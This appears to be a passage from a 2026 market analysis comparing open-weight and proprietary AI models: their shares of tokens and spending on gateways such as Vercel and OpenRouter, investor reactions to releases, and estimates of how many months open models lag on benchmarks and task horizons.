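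Two newer models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, are better evidence of that. Both were built for agents doing long tasks, and both cost much more than DeepSeek's models. Vercel found that daily use of GLM 5.2 on its gateway grew about fiftyfold in the two weeks after 16 June. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and its daily volume tripled between launch week and the end of the month. By then the average K3 request was as long as the average request to Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that customers were giving the two models similar kinds of work. Use of older Kimi models fell only slightly, so K3 had brought in new work. Vercel calls GLM 5.2 and K3 the first open-weight models to run a meaningful share of the workloads that proprietary developers had held.

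Rapid growth after a launch can reflect curiosity. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, told Kulp that adoption of open-weight and Chinese models had spiked whenever a new Chinese model attracted attention. Kharazian called the growth in business spending on open weights "marginal but meaningful". Ramp found that 6.1% of businesses that bought AI paid for an open-weight platform in July, which fits that description better than talk of a boom.

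Individual models clearly do not stay in use for long. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. In an earlier analysis of OpenRouter's rankings, Tunguz found that MiniMax and Kimi had overtaken DeepSeek among open-weight models, and that later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent had changed the order again. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the first of its monthly reports, noted that customers were using more open models but showed no loyalty to particular developers.

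Teams switch quickly between proprietary models too. Claude Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, according to Kitson. More of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

Use of open-weight models as a group has lasted longer than use of individual models. Tunguz found that each cluster of releases brought a surge of testing, after which token use settled at a higher level. The open-weight share in Vercel's published monthly figures rose at every reading between April and October, even as customers moved from one model to the next. A company that replaces DeepSeek with GLM is still using open weights. Its second switch is probably easier than its first because it has already built the tests and connections it needs.

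Databricks provides the best evidence of a limit. The open-weight share on its gateway reached about 33% in September and then levelled off at around 31%, according to a Tunguz analysis cited by Le Monde Informatique. OpenAI cut its prices sharply during the same period, which could plausibly have stopped the rise, though the timing does not prove it. Customers already wanted OpenAI's cheap models. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest in its family, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July. If buyers want any model that is cheap and good enough, a proprietary developer can sell them one, so the price argument for open weights holds only while they remain cheaper. The rise did not stop everywhere, however, as open-weight use on OpenRouter kept growing through November.

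### Companies that moved and companies still testing

Some companies have moved work from proprietary models to open-weight ones. The clearest cases are Lindy, the startup that replaced Claude with DeepSeek as its default, and Coinbase, which did something similar for its engineers. The businesses Kulp interviewed in August 2026 had not gone that far.

SmartBear was in the middle of a large experiment. It had spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do, with little concern for cost. Only recently had it begun to ask whether it could get the same results for less money. Nowlan planned to send some prompts to open-weight models if the tests showed that this would save money. Smartsheet was exploring open-weight models but still mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon.

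Tanium, a cybersecurity company, was evaluating Inkling, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Tanium's chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, said that Inkling matched proprietary models on some tasks. Tanium still had to work out how to govern its use, and Kaur described many early decisions about which model to choose and how to host it. These decisions take staff time before the company saves any money, which helps explain why companies don't switch immediately even when open-weight models are much cheaper.

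Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, called open weights "definitely a top topic with clients" but said, "I don't see it at scale at this point." He expected adoption to remain cyclical. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, celebrated a record day on 22 August, when open-weight models handled 62% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but wrote that "enterprise adoption is still early". He explained that coding tools and other software still needed changes before they could work with any model (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). By contrast, Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) took the gateway's records as strong evidence that developers' interest had turned into production use.

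Likens and Constellation Research can both be right, because a consultant sees how many companies use open-weight models, while gateway data shows how many tokens those models handle. Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29% of all tokens on its gateway. On OpenRouter, the average agent conversation uses as many tokens as 460 human ones. A few software companies that use agents heavily can therefore greatly increase the open-weight share of tokens while most of PwC's clients are still running trials.

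Iz Beltagy, who directs AI research at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that businesses in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare tend to move to open weights first, because they want to keep their data on their own machines. So do businesses that have finished experimenting and have enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter. If he is right, adoption should spread as more companies reach that later stage, which SmartBear was just entering.

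Some seem to have done so soon after Likens spoke, since the open-weight share of tokens at Databricks more than quadrupled between July and September. Databricks customers also began trying more suppliers. Le Monde Informatique reported that 64% of the companies on its gateway had used only one model provider in July, and only 28% had by 2 November. But that count is cumulative from 20 July, and a single request to a second provider removes a company from the one-provider group, so the drop includes companies that tried another model once and went back.

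## What the usage figures measure, and the view that work is being divided

A third group of analysts thinks that open-weight and proprietary models are coming to be used for different kinds of work. Companies give routine jobs that use many tokens to cheap open-weight models, and they pay for the best proprietary models where mistakes are expensive. Open-weight models could then process most of the tokens while proprietary developers kept most of the revenue.

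Vercel's analysts hold this view, writing in August 2026 that buyers sort models by what a task requires, then choose on price among the models that qualify. In their view, a cheap DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Opus "were never competing". Databricks published an article in November on why companies use both open-weight and top proprietary models, weighing cost, data control and governance. Both companies sell tools for using many models at once, so they benefit if customers divide their work this way.

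### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

Kitson reported that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but received 14% of estimated spending. Anthropic alone received 64%, and its share had been at least 61% every month since December 2025. OpenRouter reported that open-weight models handled more than 70% of its tokens in November, while proprietary models received nearly three-quarters of spending. Vaughan-Nichols concluded that open-weight models had become the choice for high-volume use, while proprietary developers kept the high end of the market.

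Coding, the largest use of Vercel's gateway, is divided in the same way. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens, and Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money spent on coding. These shares don't measure how hard the tasks were. But customers can change models on the gateway by editing one line of code, so they have little reason to overpay out of habit, and Anthropic's customers probably think some of their work needs its models.

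Heavy users also divide their work among many models. In its first index, Vercel found that high-volume workloads ran on more than 30 models on average. Three in four teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between those months.

Vercel also found that teams' costs per token were moving towards the average. A quarter of these teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% in July, and most of them had been paying well above average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more, typically after paying less than average. This could mean that teams are learning to combine cheap and expensive models. It could also be chance, because a team with an unusually expensive month will often have a more ordinary one next, whatever its strategy.

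Work does not divide strictly between open-weight and proprietary models. According to Kitson, OpenAI's two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of spending on its models between 4 and 16 September. Their tokens therefore cost, on average, about 6.6 times as much as those from OpenAI's other models, which is close to the overall price gap between proprietary and open-weight models. OpenAI sells to both parts of the market, whereas Anthropic has no very cheap model. Its least expensive, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, compared with a sixteenth for DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

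### The price gap behind the shares

Token share and spend share together show how much more customers pay for the average proprietary token. Suppose customers in August bought 100 million tokens for $100. Open-weight models would have supplied 56 million for $14, or 25 cents per million. Proprietary models would have supplied 44 million for $86, or $1.95 per million, which is 7.8 times as much. Vaughan-Nichols reached the same figure. The table repeats the calculation for other months, using Vercel's shares for June.

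| Gateway and month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average proprietary price as a multiple of the open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter, November | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% | About 8 to 10 |

The average prices in Menlo's 2026 survey give a lower multiple, about 5.4. The gap already existed in 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites research on OpenRouter between May and September of that year, when proprietary tokens cost $1.86 per million on average and open-weight tokens 23 cents. Taboga calls this a sixfold difference, but the proprietary price is about eight times the open-weight price.

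These multiples compare the prices of everything customers bought in each class, not the price of the same work done by two models, so they change whenever the mix of purchases changes. Between June and July, the multiple on Vercel's gateway fell from about 10 to 6, mainly because customers started using Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel calculated that the gateway's average price would have stayed almost flat in July if customers had kept June's mix.

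August's figures give some support to the idea that work is being divided. The average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2%. If each class had kept its July price, the rise in the open-weight share from 36% to 56% would have lowered the average by about 24%, enough to explain the whole fall. The shares also imply that the average open-weight token became about a fifth cheaper and the average proprietary token about 5% more expensive, though rounding in the published shares means the proprietary rise could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. That rise came even though many teams had moved from Fable 5 to the less expensive Opus 5. The most likely explanation is that customers moved simple work from cheap proprietary models to open-weight ones, so expensive models made up more of the remaining proprietary use.

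Proprietary developers lost share on OpenRouter but still earned much more there than before. Between early January and late November 2026, spending grew 8.4-fold and the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold. Even if proprietary models had received all the spending in January, their three-quarters share in November would be more than six times their January revenue.

Proprietary models' share of spending must have fallen a long way. At the 2025 prices that Taboga cites, the 31% of tokens that open-weight models handled in December 2025 would have accounted for only about 5% of spending, compared with just over a quarter now. If so, spending on open-weight models has grown roughly fortyfold, from a very small base. OpenRouter found that total weekly spending had not kept pace with token use since early October, and suggested that customers had begun to manage their costs more urgently.

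### How far the boundary has moved

Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed below 4% from April to June, then more than doubled in July and rose to 14% in August. If these models were confined to cheap, easy work, their share of spending should have stayed low as their volume grew, as it did through June.

Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 account for almost all of July's increase in open-weight models' share of spending. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved, although it overtook Google in tokens. The combined share of the four largest proprietary developers fell to 89%, after seven months at 93% or higher, and Google accounted for most of the drop. Total spending on the gateway grew 37% that month, so spending on proprietary models still rose about 30%, while spending on open-weight models roughly tripled.

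The success of K3 and GLM 5.2 weakens the claim that open-weight and proprietary models serve separate markets. More accurately, the market has expensive and cheap tiers, and open-weight developers have begun to sell in the expensive one. Proprietary developers still lead there, but the figures contain no evidence that the boundary between the two groups is permanent.

Many AI agents now run on cheaper models, even though they work through long tasks with little help, which might seem to call for expensive ones. In the first full week of January, agents' tokens on OpenRouter cost $1.00 per million, compared with 82 cents for human users' tokens. By the week of 9 November, agents' tokens cost 12 cents per million and human users' cost 41 cents. Cheaper models and caching each explain part of the fall. Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November but accounted for 54% of spending. At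 those prices, an average agent request costs about one cent, around seven times as much as a human one, because it is so much longer.

It is also unclear how much customers will pay for the best models. In Ramp's payment data, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, concluded that businesses would not pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough, Fortune reported in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, took a third of spending on OpenAI's models on Vercel's gateway within two days of its release in September, and 7.7% of all spending there over its first 12 days. Some customers will evidently pay twice as much for a model they consider better, though they may not keep doing so.

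DeepSeek's revenue shows how little money a large volume of tokens can bring in. The company had revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Fortune summarised. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but it comes to only about $10 million a month for the open-weight developer whose models are used most on OpenRouter. DeepSeek still made a loss, although its API business had a gross margin of 83%. Its revenue understates what customers spend on its models, because independent hosts keep what they earn from renting them out. Moonshot was seeking a share of such income in August, when it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting Kimi K3.

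### What each source leaves out

| Source | What is counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Tokens on its gateway, valued at developers' list prices | Direct traffic to developers; negotiated discounts; open-weight models from all but four developers |
| OpenRouter | Tokens and spending on its marketplace | Direct traffic to developers, and to hosts |
| Databricks | For the open-weight share, tokens sent to models that it hosts | Requests that its gateway passes to outside providers |
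| Ramp | Payments by its American business customers | Self-hosting; probably many open-weight models bought as part of a larger cloud or software bill |

The largest omission from the gateway figures is traffic that goes straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In late 2025, a16z put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December, which would be about 3% of the two services' combined traffic.

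That calculation leaves out direct traffic to open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, so the true figure was probably higher. It is also a year old. OpenRouter's traffic had grown to about 36 trillion tokens a day by late November 2026, and its size relative to OpenAI's may have changed in either direction. But a gateway that offers hundreds of models is more useful to a company that wants to compare Kimi with Claude than to one that uses only Claude, so gateways probably attract customers who are unusually willing to try open weights.

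Databricks counts more models as open-weight than Vercel does, including Llama, Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma as well as the main Chinese models. But its figures have a similar problem, because they leave out requests that the gateway passes to outside providers, such as those a customer sends to Anthropic under its own contract. Including these requests would lower the 31% open-weight share for early November, unless open-weight models received a similar share of them.

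Self-hosting, by contrast, leads the sources to understate open-weight use. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing through a gateway and pays for machines, electricity and staff instead of tokens, so its use is missing from all four sources. The size of the error is unknown, but it is probably largest among companies that care most about keeping data in-house.

A few heavy users can also greatly change a token share. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the business user of AI at the 99th percentile spends 281 times as much as the median user.

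Vercel and Databricks both estimate spending from developers' list prices, though Databricks applies a lower rate to cached text. A large company that has negotiated a discount from Anthropic pays less than these estimates assume, so they may overstate the proprietary share of spending. OpenRouter reports separate growth figures for paid tokens, which implies that some tokens are free. If more of the free tokens go to open-weight models and count towards their token share, the price gap between paid open-weight and proprietary tokens is narrower than the table suggests.

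### What American businesses pay for

Ramp's data come from payments, so they include companies that buy directly from developers. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during a month as adoption. A company that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

By this measure, only a minority of businesses that buy AI pay for open-weight models. The share paying open-weight platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, an increase of about a third in six months. In October, 44.8% of all businesses in the index were Anthropic customers and 40.6% were OpenAI customers, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Since 56.8% of businesses bought any AI, roughly four in five AI buyers paid Anthropic and seven in ten paid OpenAI.

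Open-weight models' share of spending is smaller still. In December, *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) put it at 1% of business AI spending, excluding self-hosting, and called it a myth that these models were rapidly gaining market share. Estimates range from 1% among Ramp's customers and 4% in Menlo's survey to 14% on Vercel's gateway and just over a quarter on OpenRouter.

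Much of this range reflects differences between the customers. Ramp's customers include ordinary businesses that may buy only ChatGPT seats, while OpenRouter's have chosen a marketplace built for comparing models. Definitions of AI spending also differ. Kharazian's figures for spending per employee include subscriptions and rented graphics processors as well as tokens. If the 1% is a share of a similarly broad total, the open-weight share of token spending would be higher.

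Spending is also concentrated. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture capital backing. The median business in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. The revenue of proprietary developers therefore depends on a few companies, many of which have the engineers to switch models. If a modest number switched, the open-weight share of spending could rise quickly even if ordinary businesses changed nothing.

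Businesses so far seem to be moving towards more expensive models. Kharazian grouped businesses by how long they had been buying AI and counted any model priced above $15 per million output tokens as a frontier model, which just excludes Kimi K3, at exactly $15. Frontier models' share of a business's AI spending rose from 25.2% after its first month with $100 of spending to 64% by month 21. This fits poorly with Iz Beltagy's view that businesses turn to open weights once they have finished experimenting. But a business can spend a larger share of its money on frontier models while sending a larger share of its tokens to cheap ones. Also, the businesses that have reached month 21 began buying by early 2025, and such early adopters may always have wanted stronger models.

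In Ramp's data, the share of use going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, Fortune (2026) reported. Their share of spending then rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October, counting Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra. Ramp may not have defined frontier models the same way each time. Still, we would expect their share of use to fall and their share of spending to hold steady or rise if companies were moving routine work to cheaper models and keeping the best ones for difficult work.

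Kharazian instead attributes lower bills mainly to price cuts across all kinds of model. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, and by another 21% in the month before the November update. Vercel found that the whole price fall on its gateway in July came from customers choosing different models. Both may be right about their own customers, since a business that buys directly from one developer benefits from that developer's price cuts without changing models.

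Like Patience, Kharazian argues that open-weight models can limit what proprietary developers charge without winning much of the market, and considers this their larger effect. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which hold down fares on routes where most passengers still fly with a larger carrier. In July, Kharazian doubted that Chinese models would take much of the market, expecting American developers to respond competitively, and by December considered that prediction correct. The timing is consistent with pressure from open-weight models, but proprietary developers also compete with one another. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI, which makes the proprietary Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Ramp's data can't distinguish that pressure from the effect of open-weight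 models.

Growth outside engineering may favour cheaper models. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but the share from customer service and support had risen to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June. Kharazian considers this work a good candidate for fast, inexpensive models, which both open-weight developers and OpenAI sell.

### How investors reacted to open-weight releases

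Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they are another way to judge who stands to lose from open weights. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared market movements around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5% both times, but different companies lost the most.

| Share price or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
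|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | Not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | Not available | −1.8% |

Taboga's explanation is that R1 changed expectations about costs. DeepSeek reported that it had trained a strong model very cheaply, so investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim. It cost about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but used so many more tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Investors therefore learned that another company could supply a model close to the best, which was worst for Z.ai and MiniMax, smaller Chinese developers that already sold similar models.

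That pattern fits the view that open-weight developers compete mainly with one another. Taboga argues that open weights redistribute profits within the industry rather than eliminate them, because customers buy a whole service, of which the weights are only one part. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Taboga also argues that only a small group of customers has the hardware and staff to turn published weights into a working service. This is true of self-hosting, but companies without those resources can rent the same model and pay by the token.

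The share prices are weak evidence about expected revenue. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga therefore describes the falls without claiming that the models caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

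Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied many more releases, 23 open-weight and 24 proprietary models from late 2022 to 2025, but looked mainly at government bonds. Björkegren compared yields, the annual return investors receive for holding a bond, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical proprietary release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open-weight one.

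The difference did not depend on how capable the models were or whether they were Chinese. It may arise because investors expect open weights to spread the gains from AI more widely, or because they expect companies to borrow more to build their own systems around open-weight models. Björkegren also found hints that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open-weight releases, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion. Bond yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole economy, so they cannot show how much revenue investors expect either kind of developer to earn.

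## How far open models trail and whether they will keep pace

On Vercel and OpenRouter, the average proprietary token costs six to ten times as much as the average open-weight one. Customers will keep paying that premium only while proprietary models can do work that open-weight models cannot. Analysts who measured the gap in 2026 found that the best open-weight models were two to ten months behind. Their estimates differ mostly because they used different tests.

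### How analysts measure the lag

Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail start with an index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. The lag is the number of days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first proprietary model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

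Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. A comparison made on release day therefore understates how far open-weight models trail.

An open model can also match a proprietary model from a few months earlier and still trail the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM 5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5, released a week before GLM 5.2, had already scored 60.

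Averaging the lag over many days avoids the release-day problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this with its Capabilities Index for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading proprietary model was not clearly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

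The estimated lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and applied a lenient rule, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the proprietary model's, the average lag would be six months.

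Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026 (plausible range 148 to 159), while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier (plausible range 151 to 161). K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by the stricter rule, so it was more than five months behind, but it probably had by Epoch's rule because the two ranges overlap so much.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the model that opened each one. It uses different tests for each era because a test stops distinguishing between models once developers have trained for it. In the first era, open-weight models took about 17 months to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5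 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM 5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and six months is well over half of 8.5. Their measure also counts only the time taken to reach an old target. OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era, so open-weight models could reach each old target sooner without getting any closer to the newest one.

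One forecast that open-weight models would fully catch up has already failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin, who founded a company that rents out open-weight models (Doubleword), extrapolated the trend in the lag and expected an open-weight model to draw level on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

### Why the lag at work may be longer

Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by more on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones. It measured the time between a proprietary model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. Across about 110 such intervals, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on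 private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the gap was much wider on an unpublished benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real faults in published software, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, although the results DeepSeek had chosen to publish implied about two. DeepSeek's own technical paper was more modest and put the lag at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations,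 an American think tank.

CAISI combines the results using a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro completes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93% of the time.

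GLM 5.2 did better overall but had the same weakness. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it scored 42% on PortBench, well below both Opus 4.8 (61%) and the older Opus 4.6.

The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train harder for the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Faulty hosting could instead explain some private results, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through independent hosts, whose mistakes can make a model slightly worse. It cannot explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on servers it controlled and checked the set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, which matters because a US agency might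 be suspected of wanting American models to win.

Even private tests probably miss part of the difference, because test tasks are usually more self-contained and easier to mark than a company's work. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that large proprietary developers also learn more from business customers and care less about test scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, yet Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They give part of the credit to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product built around its models, so a company that switched models could lose some quality that tests of the model alone would not measure.

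The gap also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building website interfaces in tests run by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted only 12 wins for K3 over Fable 5 on the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Mozilla found K3 almost level with Sol on command-line tasks and well behind Fable 5 on professional work marked by experts. The 92-point gap on professional work means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. An open-weight model struggled even more with very long documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% on finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

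Other estimates measure individual skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on security and on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
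| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best models each day, general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public and eight private tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM 5.2, public and private tests | 6 months |
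| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM 5.3, computer security | 6–7 months |

These estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure has come down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, as Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 465*. Epoch's average went up by a month. For a company choosing a model for ordinary work, six to eight months is probably a better guide than three or four, because the longer estimates come from tests that are harder to train for.

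### The same lag in months, a wider gap in hours

A lag of a few months can mean a large and growing difference in what models can do. The best way to see this is to measure models by the length of task they can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve for each model that relates task length to its chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than the person did.

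Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that proprietary models' horizons double every 5.5 months, and from the two figures it calculated that proprietary models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

If open-weight models also doubled every 5.5 months, the lag would stay at 4.4 months and the ratio at 1.74, but the difference in hours would double every 5.5 months too. The jobs that only a proprietary model could finish would keep getting longer and probably more valuable.

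Mozilla also estimates, however, that open-weight models double every 3.9 months. The table starts from a 12-hour proprietary horizon and works out both cases.

| Months later | Proprietary horizon | Open-weight horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | Open-weight horizon, doubling every 3.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 5.5 | 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 18.3 hours |
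| 11 | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 48.7 hours |

If both of Mozilla's doubling times held, open-weight models would catch up in about 10.7 months (0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5)) and then take the lead. The 4.4-month lag and the ratio of 1.74 would be true only at the start. Mozilla's figures are arithmetically consistent, but they imply that the lag is shrinking fast, so they cannot support a steady four-month delay.

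The faster doubling time is the least certain of these numbers. In its updates up to May 2026, METR had added no open-weight model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives that model's horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. If open-weight models started from 58 minutes and their horizon doubled every 3.9 months, they would reach 12 hours in January 2027, about 11 months after Opus 4.6. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and revised earlier estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the 58-minute figure may be somewhat off. METR also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so the gap will be hard to measure once models pass that point.

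Researchers at Lyptus found a larger ratio for computer security. In their data, horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. Open-weight models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as proprietary models can. The horizon also depends on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million.

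Kimi K3's results on one long exercise also support this. AISI and CAISI tested several models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM 5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest proprietary models completed it in six and seven (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Agents doing ordinary work also have to get many steps right in a row, so a modest difference in reliability at each step becomes a large difference in how often they finish the task.

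Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. When the leading models improve faster, a four-month lag means a larger gap in capability.

### Why developers give models away

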